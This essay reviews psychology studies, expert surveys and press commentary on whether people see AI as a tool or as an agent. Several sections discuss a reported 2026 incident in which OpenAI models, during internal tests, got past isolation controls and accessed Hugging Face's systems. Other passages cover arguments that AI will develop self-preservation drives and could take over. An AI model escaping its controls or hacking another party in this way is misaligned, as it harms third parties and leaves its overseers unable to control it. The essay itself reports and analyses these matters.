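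This resembles Byrnes's account, since in both cases an explanation removes the impression that something special is happening. But a card trick can seem magical without anyone thinking that the cards have goals. Willingness to use AI also doesn't imply a belief in its agency, since people are happy to use tools. In another study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI thought it less capable and were more afraid of its effect on humanity, but were still slightly more interested in using it. Tully and colleagues measured what people already knew rather than teaching them anything, so other differences between the groups could also have affected the results.

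Researchers have also tried teaching people how LLMs work. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 141 people played an LLM in training by predicting the next piece of a text, imitating model answers and picking the response that would earn a higher reward. Another 133 watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then dealt with a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated reason, or recommended a hotel. Those who had played the LLM had 42% lower odds of being persuaded, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

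We can't conclude that a persuasive chatbot seemed less like an agent to the people who had taken the tutorial. They might even have resisted the chatbot because they thought it was trying to get something from them. The tutorial also included examples of manipulation, which could have made them wary whether or not they learned anything about the mechanism. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups.

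In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Pope and Tedre (2026) had 162 computing students at a Finnish university train a tiny language model in a web browser and watch its output develop from random characters into readable text. Before and after the exercise, the students explained why language models sometimes write things that are false or strange. The share who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%. Pope and Tedre describe an overall shift away from treating the model as an intelligent agent, though much of the change they report came from students giving up factual mistakes, such as the belief that the model had searched the web badly.

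The study had no comparison group, and students who have just chosen training data for homework will naturally mention it. They were also explaining errors, and people often give mechanical explanations even for human errors. We might say that a friend forgot a name because she was tired, without doubting that she has goals.

Even if lessons about AI make people see less agency in it, the lessons may be correcting a mistake. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends teaching people about AI because fluent conversation can make a statistical process look like understanding or care. A good course might persuade students that a chatbot doesn't care about them while still letting them think it pursues goals. To test this, researchers would have to ask about caring and goals separately, before and after the lessons.

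### Experts who see a tool and experts who see an agent

The claim about technical knowledge applies most directly to experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Of these, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives, while 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. So, on the whole, these experts did not think AI could only ever be an automaton.

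Field describes two opposing views, of AI as a "controllable tool" and as an "uncontrollable agent". People who thought future AIs will be tools also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn an AI off if it behaves badly. Those who believed in self-preservation drives tended to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These correlations don't show that experts fall neatly into two camps. The average answer about tools was 3.06 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), almost exactly neutral.

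The table gives the average agreement in each professional group.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

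People in industry agreed most that future AIs will be tools, as proponents of the dualist explanation would expect if people who build AI see the machinery most clearly. But the groups disagreed more about danger and control than about goals. Safety researchers only leaned against the idea that AIs will be tools, and the other two groups leaned towards expecting self-preservation drives.

These averages also come from very few people, about eight safety researchers and 14 people from industry, judging by the survey's percentages. If one safety researcher had answered 5 instead of 1, the group's average would have risen by half a point. Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates that 10% responded. People with strong views on AI risk may have been more likely to reply, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge.

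Field's preferred explanation for the pattern is that experts differ in how much they know about AI safety. Many had barely heard of instrumental convergence, the term for Russell's point that staying in operation helps with almost any task. Among those who knew the concept well, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools, compared with 41% of the rest. An expert who knows the argument has a reason to expect drives that nobody programmed, while one who doesn't may never have considered that possibility. On this explanation, experts who see AI as a tool do so because they are unfamiliar with the argument, not because they understand better how the systems work.

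The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety. Field tested whether a short reading would change experts' minds by randomly assigning them either a warning about AI or technology in general, such as one by Russell, or an ordinary news article about AI. Neither kind of passage changed their opinions much. This is slight evidence against the idea that experts only need to hear the arguments, but the test was weak because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it.

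Occupation could also matter because engineers fix faults in existing systems, while safety researchers think about systems that might exist later. One respondent wrote that LLMs are "non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Another complained that people wrongly assume warnings about catastrophe are only about LLMs. These two respondents could agree about today's chatbots and disagree only about later systems.

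The more worried respondents were slightly less familiar with technical machine learning. This result fits the prediction best, but it is weak evidence about whether understanding an AI system makes it seem passive. Field asked about terms such as "Markov random fields", a topic in statistics that an expert could know well without knowing how a chatbot arrives at its answers. The survey also didn't include members of the public, so it can't show whether experts deny AI agency more than other people do.

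Some of the people who know best how AI systems work are among the most worried about them. As Field notes, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio argue that intelligent machines could endanger human civilisation, while Yann LeCun puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at effectively zero. The three shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the technology behind LLMs, so a difference in technical understanding probably doesn't explain their disagreement. Their example shows that close knowledge of the technology is compatible with either view, though three people are too few to refute a claim about what experts tend to think.

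Byrnes's account allows for this. If knowing that a thing has a mechanism makes it seem passive, the effect should be weakest in people who are also used to thinking of their own brains as mechanisms. They have to explain human goals without appealing to a vitalistic force, and can then ask whether the same explanation might apply to a machine. Byrnes himself thinks an algorithm in the brain produces people's decisions, and he works on AI safety. Field didn't ask respondents how they think about brains, so we don't know whether the experts who call AI a tool would make an exception for human beings.

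## What other reasons do people have for calling AI a tool?

People may call AI "just a tool" for reasons that require no belief about what living things can do. An engineer may just be used to software that waits for commands. That engineer may make no exception for human beings, and may never have wondered whether brains are different. Other people want to keep humans accountable for what machines do, want humans to remain special, or have studied the technology and concluded that it is a tool.

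An event in July 2026 prompted people to give most of these reasons in print. During internal security tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called this evidence that AI agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Many commentators thought the models had only done what people built them to do.

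### Software that waits for commands

In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Prepare ordinary workers for how AI will change their careers* (2026), a former software developer recalls that programs used to do the tasks their developers had designed, and that somebody had to give them access to any other system they needed. An incident disturbed the developer because it violated these assumptions, not because the machines might be intelligent. The developer remains unconvinced by many doom scenarios. So years of experience can lead a person to think of software as passive, and they can begin to doubt this when software behaves differently, without changing their mind about life or souls.

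Chatbots used to fit the same pattern. *Agency and Agents* (Mollick, 2026) points out that for much of the last few years AI sat in a chat window until somebody asked it for something. Even when it could do hours of work, a person generally had to choose the work. Mollick writes that this is "no longer always true", but people who formed their opinion of chatbots in 2023 were generalising correctly from what they had seen.

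People may also be thinking of different products when they answer questions about AI. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who's in charge here?*, Amit Goldenberg of Harvard Business School describes a range from a tool "like autocorrect" to an agent with a name and a personality. Someone who thinks of autocorrect when a survey mentions AI has good reason to call it a tool.

No published experiment seems to have tested the habit explanation directly. The closest evidence is that Levin's students expected more goal-directed behaviour from a robot if they had first watched robots inspect objects. The paid study participants on Prolific had more experience with AI than the general public and saw slightly less mind in it. This is only weak evidence against the habit explanation, because most of their experience was probably with chatbots that wait for a question, which would strengthen the habit.

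Researchers could test whether habit explains the tool view by giving one group an assistant that starts tasks unprompted and another group the same assistant set to wait for instructions. If it does, people in the first group should be more willing after a few weeks to say that the assistant has goals. If people hold the tool view because they believe that only living things can act, the two groups should give the same answer, since neither assistant is alive.

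### Keeping humans accountable

Some people call AI a tool because they worry that calling it anything else will let people escape blame. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, objected to calling OpenAI's models "rogue". In Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, he paraphrases the message as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model". Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, similarly criticises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for describing the models as a civilisation and some of them as "brave comrades". Olson thinks such language distracts from the failures of people at OpenAI, who had spotted warning signs months earlier and not acted on them.

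A year earlier, Anoush Margaryan, a visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, made a more general case in *AI is not an agent* (2025). She responds to the historian Yuval Harari, who had said that AI is an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. She thinks that people who see AI as a competitor take agency away from humans and give it to machines, or really to those who design and control the machines. She also rejects the idea of AI as a collaborator, because genuine collaborators need a similar capacity for intentional action and moral responsibility. She prefers to see AI as a tool because this keeps humans in charge and makes the technology serve their purposes.

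Margaryan cites the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, who argue that AI systems should be developed as intelligent tools that help humans flourish, rather than as proxies for human agency. This advice about what to build would be pointless if AI could only ever be a tool, so a person who gives it is hardly assuming that machines cannot act.

But Margaryan also argues that current AI is not an agent. In her view, an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own behaviour and reflects on itself, and machines can't yet do these things. This idea of agency requires more than acting towards goals, though it doesn't mention life. Elsewhere she objects to a "mechanistic view of life" that treats humans as imperfect machines, and she ends with the Russian philosopher Berdyaev's remark that a person must be "a free spirit". The same writer can hold both a concern for accountability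 and something close to dualism, which will make it hard to work out which of them led to the conclusion.

The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how framing affects public opinion, recommends calling AI a product. *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, written by a FrameWorks staff member for The Contrarian, argues that talk of agents with motives leads policymakers to think about keeping the agents out or punishing them, whereas thinking about products would lead them to look at the companies that make AI and see that they can regulate those companies.

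These writers may be right about the effects of language, but a bad effect doesn't make a statement false. Holding humans accountable also doesn't require denying that AI has agency. If a dog bites a neighbour, we can hold its owner responsible without pretending that the dog did nothing. Carro and Lagnado's participants seem to have reasoned like this when they held a negligent developer responsible for the bank robbery but didn't excuse the AI.

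Wanting to hold someone accountable can also lead people to reject the word "tool". In *AI is not “just a tool”*, a post on a programmer's personal blog, Brett Codes (2026) complains that software developers say "it's how you use it" to avoid awkward questions about who made a model, from what data and at what cost. Calling AI a tool shifts responsibility from its maker to its users, just as calling it rogue shifts responsibility from its maker to the AI. Brett Codes, like the FrameWorks Institute, prefers the word "product".

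If people call AI a tool in order to keep humans accountable, their answers should depend on whether anyone could use AI agency as an excuse. Researchers could test this by telling half the participants in a study that the law holds developers liable for whatever their AI systems do, and then asking everyone whether the systems have goals of their own. If accountability is the motive, participants who were told about the law should be less likely to deny AI agency. If the motive is habit or dualist beliefs, there is no reason to expect a difference between the groups.

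### Keeping humans special

A person might also call AI a tool out of pride in being human. If planning and thinking are what set us apart, a machine that plans and thinks is a threat. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* reports three experiments, with 920 Chinese participants in total, on how people respond to this threat.

In the first experiment in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, 240 people read one of two texts or nothing. One text stated that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, and the other that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner still had very little. Participants then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 4.65 among those who read about robots with a lot of agency, 5.20 among those who read about robots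 with little, and 5.01 among those who read nothing.

In the second experiment, 350 people again read one of the two texts, then rated whether the boundary between humans and machines was becoming blurred. People who had read about robots with a lot of agency agreed more (5.10 versus 4.09 on a seven-point scale), and this accounted for part of the drop in how essential they thought agency was to humans. They didn't change their ratings of experience, which covered having desires, emotions and a personality.

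In the third experiment, 330 people read about progress in robotics. Half then read that robots' behaviour is enough to show that they have agency similar to ours. The other half read that it isn't enough, because the mechanisms behind it are fundamentally different. The first group rated agency as only slightly less essential to humans than the second group did.

The researchers explain these results with social identity theory, the idea that people want their own groups to be distinct from others. When robots catch up with humans in one respect, people decide that this respect matters less. The experiments don't fit well with the view that people call AI a tool to feel special, because participants readily accepted that robots had agency. In the first experiment, they rated robots' agency at 5.18 out of 7 after reading about ChatGPT and at 3.06 after reading about the Roomba. They kept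 humans special by changing their view of humans, which doesn't require denying anything about machines.

The scale is also a problem because it ran from "more essential for robots" to "more essential for humans". A participant who had just read that ChatGPT plans well might have given a lower number because planning now seemed important for robots, without thinking it any less essential for humans. Earlier studies had found no change in how important people thought the trait that machines seemed to share. The researchers suggest this is because those studies used traits such as computation, which people had long associated with machines.

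The text about mechanisms is more relevant to the dualist explanation than the main result. People who read that robots and humans work in fundamentally different ways had a much weaker sense that the boundary between them was blurring (4.02, compared with 5.66 in the other half). The remark "it's just statistics" might reassure people for the same reason. If so, they could repeat it because they like how it makes them feel, whether or not they think a statistical process can never act.

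*Beyond ethics and aesthetics* describes a related motive in art. If an image generator is a passive instrument like a brush or a camera, the person who typed the prompt is still the artist. Engen (2026), in *Slutt å kalle KI et verktøy* (Norwegian for "Stop calling AI a tool"), thinks this gives the user too much credit. Playing well takes skill even on a good guitar, but AI lets anyone produce the same text, skilled or not. For Engen, using AI is more like ordering work from a contractor, and people don't call contractors tools. Yet Engen agrees that AI has no agenda in the strict sense and attributes its apparent will to probability calculations and data. A person can therefore reject the word "tool" without thinking that AI has goals, so asking people about the word may be an unreliable way to measure belief in AI agency.

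People who want to protect human uniqueness should be most reluctant to attribute agency to the most capable AI systems, because those systems threaten it most. Ladak and colleagues found the reverse. Of the AI systems, participants rated a robot puppy lowest in agency and a Diplomacy-playing program highest. But participants may simply have noticed that the program can do more. A more informative study would first remind some participants of other things that make humans special, such as love or humour, and then ask everyone about the same AI system. If people call AI a tool out of pride, those who were reminded should attribute more agency to it.

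### A judgement about the technology

Some people call AI a tool after long study of how it works and how technologies spread. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI, like electricity or the internet, is a technology that can transform society without being anything like a separate species. They mean this as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They view AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and don't think staying in control will require technical breakthroughs.

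Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool for reasons that don't depend on whether it is alive. They observe that earlier technologies took a long time to spread through the economy, and they expect AI's largest effects to take decades. In the meantime, they expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and controlling AI to become a growing part of many people's jobs. They reject the idea that AI is an agent in determining its own future, which is a claim about who shapes society rather than about whether a program can pursue a goal. They leave open whether it helps an individual user to think of a particular system as a tool or as something like an intern.

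The phrase "can and should" deserves some suspicion, since people who think we should stay in control may be too quick to believe we can. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls the view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong", though its author thinks some of the policy conclusions may be correct. The author disputes the inference that AI is continuous with past technologies because its effects are gradual. A technology could spread slowly because hospitals and courts are slow to change, and still pursue goals nobody intended wherever people use it.

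In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they still think human and organisational change will set the pace. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat these tests regularly with better models.

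Narayanan and Kapoor's willingness to test their view is the best sign that it is a judgement about evidence. They would have to revise their prediction if AI agents started to produce good open-ended research, or if organisations kept losing control of them, whereas someone who thinks that machines cannot act even in principle would not have to revise anything. Until the evidence changes, the two sides will say much the same thing.

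### An open appeal to life

The investor Marc Andreessen stated his reasons in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which called the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. He argued that evolution primed animals, including us, to fight for survival, but that AI is not a living being. He described it as mathematics and code, running on computers that people build, own and control. He concluded that AI has no wants or goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will.

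Andreessen combined two arguments. The evolutionary argument doesn't require living things to have any special power. A biologist who regards animals as machines could agree that natural selection gave them a drive to survive and that nothing similar has happened to computers. But Russell's argument about self-preservation doesn't depend on an evolved drive. Andreessen's other argument is that AI has no goals because it isn't alive. This is the life-machine division, applied to the danger that AI risk researchers worry about.

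So at least one influential person, Andreessen, holds a belief much like the one the dualist explanation attributes to most people. But he stated it openly, and we can't infer from one essay how many others hold it without saying so. His firm also invests in AI companies, which gives him another reason to play down the danger. Some philosophers defend a link between life and agency with far more detailed arguments than his.

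Few of the comments on the Hugging Face incident come close to this view. DT Next's *AI hype* points out that an AI model has "no body, no needs" and no stake in anything, and acts on goals we give it. The concern with bodies and needs sounds like an appeal to life, but the article also mentions that today's models do not learn while they run and are static between prompts. Engineers could change both without making anything alive.

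Researchers could test whether life is what matters by describing a mouse that scientists have bred and trained to search for survivors in collapsed buildings, and a robot that searches in the same way. In both cases, humans chose the task and would be accountable for the results. If people credit the mouse with goals but not the robot, even when told that the two behave identically, then neither habit nor accountability is likely to explain the difference.

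### "It was asked to do something, and it did it"

Sceptics most often interpreted the incident as the models following their instructions. The National's *No, AI does not have 'free will'* (2026) calls it an example of systems behaving exactly as designed. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity: "It was asked to do something, and it did it."

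This is true of the goal, since OpenAI wanted the models to solve the test, but not of the means. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to solve it. Ramarao Kanneganti, an executive at an Indian AI company, blurs the same distinction in The New Indian Express. He expects AI to "follow our directions faithfully" and compares it to a cleaner who may enter a house only by the front door. If the door is locked, an older system stops, a more capable one looks for a spare key, and an even more capable one tries to find another way in. That last system is not following directions faithfully, because the cleaner was allowed to use only the front door.

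The former developer and Mollick have the stronger argument here, since a mere tool would not have chosen a method its users had ruled out. Mollick defines agency as "the initiative to act" and regards the incident as the most important evidence that AI no longer always waits for someone to give it work. Neither concludes that the models were conscious or wanted to escape.

Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* gives the most careful defence of the opposite view. Its author defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and proposes testing for it by asking whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. The models in the incident kept working on goals that humans had set, even when the tasks were impossible. The author argues that real agents would have questioned the tasks and broken out to be free.

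However, a few of the models refused to take part and called the hack unethical. The author dismisses this as statistical variation because the same models refused in some runs and joined in others. We can reasonably expect consistency from someone who claims to act on principle. But if obedience shows that a system has no agency and refusal is only noise, it is hard to see how any AI system could pass the test. People are inconsistent too, and their goals also come from somewhere, such as their upbringing.

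The author then adds that we should avoid attributing real agency to AI because we might then hold the systems responsible instead of the people who make and run them. This accountability argument is a reason to be careful about what we say, but it doesn't support the claim that the models lack agency.

Many of these commentators were alarmed, whereas proponents of the dualist explanation expect people who see AI as a tool to be relaxed about it. *AI companies are creating 'all-powerful psychopaths.' Maybe not a great idea?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) says that the models did exactly what they were supposed to do, and that this is the most worrying part. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy told the columnist that the incident was no evidence of consciousness or malice, and that dangerous behaviour without malicious intent is arguably the most important problem. The Social Europe article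 compares the models to Nick Bostrom's imaginary paperclip maximiser, an AI that destroys humanity to make more paperclips. AI risk researchers use this example to illustrate unintended goals, and the article accepts the danger while describing the machine as an instrument without agency.

Higgins (2026) rejects the "rogue" story without being alarmed. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, he blames the panic on journalists and other observers who repeated the industry's account of how powerful its agents are. He thinks that OpenAI failed to restrict the models properly and that they followed a logical path to an outside server. Like Olson and Klingebiel, he distrusts the company's description of events, and this distrust could lead a person to call AI a tool whatever they believe about machines.

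Accountability comes up far more often than life in these comments. But people who write opinion columns about a hack are bound to discuss who was to blame, and an unspoken belief would not appear in a column. Surveys of the general public would be more useful. The Sentience Institute asked Americans in 2023 whether LLMs have their own goals and motivations, and it could ask again now that many people have read about models that did something nobody told them to do. If belief in AI goals has risen most among people who followed the news, habit would explain the earlier answers better than a fixed belief about what machines can do.

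## Do descriptions of AI change what people believe about its agency?

People who argue over whether to call AI a tool, an agent or a product assume that the wording affects what others believe. A new description should change people's minds very little if they see AI as a tool because of a deep belief that only living things can act, but it could change them a lot if they are relying on habit or the few facts they have heard. Several research groups have now varied the description and measured the effect.

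### Machines, tools and companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed American adults with no background in computing one of three videos about LLMs, each under five minutes long. The machine video explained how an LLM produces text, and the tool video explained which tasks it is good for. The companion video used Dennett's intentional stance to present LLMs as possible social partners with agency and intentions. A fourth group watched no video. The 470 participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities.

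People who had watched the companion video rated LLMs' capacities at 2.76 on average, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. They gave higher ratings to cognitive capacities such as reasoning and remembering (5.00 versus 4.47) and to capacities the researchers called emotional (2.15 versus 1.62). The emotional capacities matter more here because they included having intentions and free will. Ratings of bodily capacities hardly differed. The overall difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers weren't simply repeating what they had heard. It also appeared in a second study of 604 people nine months later.

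A five-minute video changed people's views, which suggests they did not firmly believe that a lifeless thing cannot have intentions. But the change was small, and even after the companion video, the average for the group that included intentions was close to the bottom of the scale. The researchers took their measurements straight after the video, so the effect may not last.

The machine and tool videos did not change the ratings of mental capacities, probably because most people already thought of LLMs as machines or tools. The machine video explained the mechanism, so this result counts a little against the idea that learning how a thing works makes it seem less of an agent. However, the emotional ratings were already so low that they had little room to fall. The companion video also explained how LLMs learn from data, and its viewers still saw more of a mind in them.

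In the second study, participants also answered eight factual questions with the help of an invented LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who hadn't yet used Theta rated the cognitive capacities of LLMs at 5.83, compared with 5.41 among those who had. Among people who had watched the tool video, the ratings were 5.33 and 4.79. So using an unreliable system for a few minutes undid part of the companion video's effect, as we would expect if people judge AI partly by how it performs.

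### When only the wording changes

The three videos differed in content as well as wording. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) varied only the wording. Participants read seven or eight pages about either LLMs or the recommendation systems that choose what people see online. One version described AI in human terms, for example saying that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do". The neutral version of that sentence referred to the mechanisms behind the models.

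The 718 participants answered questions before and after reading these texts, including who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether humans could lose control of it. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better the results fit one hypothesis than another. On 12 of the 13 measures, the results favoured the hypothesis that human-like wording makes no difference. The results were inconclusive on the remaining measure, which asked whether AI will match human teachers.

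Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI and did change their views, which suggests that beliefs about AI are not too firm for text to change. Afterward, they thought AI's effect on society was less positive, and the evidence for this change was very strong. They also had less confidence in safety testing, though the questions about testing were different before and after, which may account for some of the change. Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. They didn't ask participants whether AI systems have goals, so their results bear on agency only indirectly. Even among people who read about catastrophe, the evidence on fear of losing control was inconclusive.

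Wording may have more effect on blame. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, asked 122 students about a medical chatbot, Dr. A.I., whose advice put several people in hospital. One version said Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" a dangerous cure, while the other used grammar that presented it as an instrument. On average, students assigned the AI almost the same responsibility in both versions (50 and 49 out of 100). Only students with little experience of AI held it more responsible when the text made it the agent. Petersen and Almor also report that the agent wording reduced the responsibility students assigned to the company. This finding depends on their statistical model, because the simple average was slightly higher with the agent wording (72) than without it (69).

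Stronger descriptions have had clearer effects. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, participants gave an AI system more responsibility for a work of art when it was described as an artist than when it was described as a human artist's tool. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* described an AI named Tony that could make intentional decisions and liked playing the guitar. People blamed AI more when they saw more of a mind in it. But a reader who is told that a system makes intentional decisions has learned an alleged fact that gives them a reason to blame it more. The same is true of the bank robbery in Carro and Lagnado's experiments, where blame rose when the crime was the AI's own idea.

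A label can also change how people work. The consulting firm BCG asked more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals to check a document that contained errors. According to Fortune (2026), some thought a human employee had written it, some an AI tool, and some a named AI "employee". BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when they thought the AI was an employee. They also accepted 9 percentage points less accountability themselves and assigned 8 points more to the AI. The researchers found little sign of these effects among managers whose companies didn't already list AI agents on their organisation charts, so the label seems to have mattered mainly where colleagues already treated AI as a member of staff. Even there, managers could have left the checking to an AI employee without believing that it wanted anything.

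### An assistant that changes its own goals

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, told people that an AI had its own goals. They invented an assistant called Corion that does calculations and summarises information. In their first experiment, half of the 254 American participants read that Corion acts independently and can turn itself on at any time. In this version, Corion turned itself on when a cool breeze blew in, stopped doing maths and decided to read about wind and heat instead. The other half read that Corion stayed off until somebody needed a calculation.

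A second experiment, with 256 people, varied sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. Participants read that Corion either took intense pleasure in the breeze or felt nothing. The table shows how much each description raised participants' ratings, in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| What participants rated | Effect of describing Corion as autonomous | Effect of describing Corion as sentient |
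|---|---|---|
| Corion's autonomy | 3.20 | 1.64 |
| Corion's sentience | 1.30 | 2.91 |
| Corion's mind in general | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| AIs deserve good treatment | 0.44 | 0.24 (could be chance) |
| Fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| AI may harm people | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Support for bans on advanced AI | 0.12 (could be chance) | 0.30 |

Participants rated the autonomy of the Corion described as autonomous at 75 out of 100, and that of the other Corion at 12. Someone who thinks a machine can only run its program should have given both a low rating, and few people seem to have done so. But participants knew that Corion was hypothetical, so they may have been reporting what the text said rather than what they thought a real machine could do.

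The ratings of capacities that a text didn't discuss are more informative. The autonomy text, which was about independence and goals, raised ratings of sentience by about 30 points, and the sentience text, which was about feelings and sensations, raised ratings of autonomy by about 37. People seem to expect the two to come together. When 100 people in a pilot study ranked the capacities that go with sentience, they included free will and life along with emotions. This association could produce something like the tool view without any belief about causation. A person who is sure that a chatbot feels nothing may assume, without thinking much about it, that it doesn't have goals either.

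The association is fairly easy to break. Two further experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, combined descriptions of the two capacities, so that some participants read about a Corion that sets its own goals but feels nothing. Describing one capacity then had only a small effect on ratings of the other. Most people evidently had no difficulty imagining a machine that acts without feeling once they had read about one.

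Pauketat and colleagues also measured how strongly participants believed that AI systems can have souls or spirits. Accounting for this belief made little difference to the results of the first two experiments. A dualist explanation predicts, more specifically, that the autonomy text should have had less effect on people who think machines cannot have souls. The researchers had the data to check this but did not report such a comparison.

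### Does an AI have to seem alive?

If people divide the world into living things that act and machines that don't, an AI that seems more alive should also seem more like an agent. Two surveys found links of this kind, but neither varied how the AI was described, so they can't show what causes what.

Vuong, La and colleagues (2023), in *How AI’s Self-Prolongation Influences People’s Perceptions of Its Autonomous Mind*, analysed answers that 266 Americans gave in 2018 about an AI they had dealt with. People who agreed more that the AI seeks to continue functioning also agreed more that it has a mind of its own. On five-point scales, each extra point of agreement with the first statement was associated with about half a point more agreement with the second among people very familiar with AI, and just under a third of a point more among those with no familiarity.

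This may not support the life-machine division, even though self-preservation is typical of living things. Saying that an AI "seeks" anything already credits it with a goal, and people who credit it with a goal will naturally be more willing to say that it has a mind. Self-preservation also doesn't require life, if Russell is right that capable machines will tend to protect themselves.

In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people in Malaysia, most of them students. Participants imagined asking a chatbot for advice on a moral dilemma, then rated such chatbots on several traits. Those who found chatbots more animate also tended to see them as having more agency (a standardised coefficient of 0.33, where 0 means no link). The link was weaker for how human chatbots seemed (0.15). Ratings of intelligence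 and likeability did not reliably predict perceived agency once the researchers controlled for the other ratings.

This result best fits the life-machine division, since students seem to have connected agency with life rather than with intelligence. But Liew and colleagues define animacy as being alive and able to act of one's own will, and agency as having independent intentions. These definitions overlap so much that some correlation was inevitable. Researchers would learn more by asking separately whether a chatbot is alive, as they did with children and the robot Sparky.

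### Two ways of explaining AI risk

Proponents of the dualist explanation think that people who warn about AI should point out hidden assumptions, such as that a human being is more than a biochemical machine. A listener who comes to see people as mechanisms that act can no longer dismiss AI agency by saying that AI is only a mechanism.

Russell and Bostrom argue, without challenging these assumptions, that a system can be dangerous whatever it is like inside. According to one such argument in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, but won't work out how to give them goals compatible with human welfare. These systems will be competent enough to gain the power to achieve their goals, so they will mostly control the future and direct it in ways that are bad for people. A critic can object, without appealing to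 souls or free will, that AI may not tend to have harmful goals, or that the same argument seems to apply to corporations, which haven't destroyed us.

No published experiment seems to have tested the first approach by challenging people's dualist assumptions and then asking them about AI. The nearest evidence is discouraging, since attempts to weaken belief in free will seem to have little effect on how people judge a particular agent. The approach could also backfire. Most of Nahmias's students denied free will to the Ertans when brain chemistry caused their decisions, and someone who learns that humans are biochemical machines might likewise decide that neither people nor computers really act. That person would no longer treat living things as an exception, but would not see AI as any more capable of pursuing a goal.

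The students were far more willing to attribute free will when the causes were thoughts, desires and plans, which suggests a way around this problem. Their answers fit compatibilism, the view that free action is possible even if every event has prior causes. So in a discussion of free will, explaining how a mechanism can have goals and plans would probably work better than insisting that people are mechanisms.

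The second approach has some indirect support. In both of the larger Corion experiments, autonomy made people think AI somewhat more harmful, while sentience made no reliable difference. This suggests that people can worry about a machine's independence for reasons other than its feelings. But the effects were small, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation in the first experiment and a tenth in the second. The most relevant comparison, between an unfeeling Corion with its own goals and one without them, showed no statistically significant difference in either experiment. Autonomy also never increased support for bans. Corion did only harmless things, such as reading about the weather, so a text that explained how unintended goals cause harm might have more effect.

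AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a rough comparison of arguments about AI risk. Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, read one argument, and estimated again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest kept it the same. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control, including one about catastrophic tools, raised estimates more than arguments about dangerous new agents.

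The poll was too noisy to establish that ranking. As a control, some participants read that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and they found this more compelling as an argument for human extinction than most of the real arguments. If the ranking is right, though, the easiest way to make people worry about AI doesn't involve its agency.

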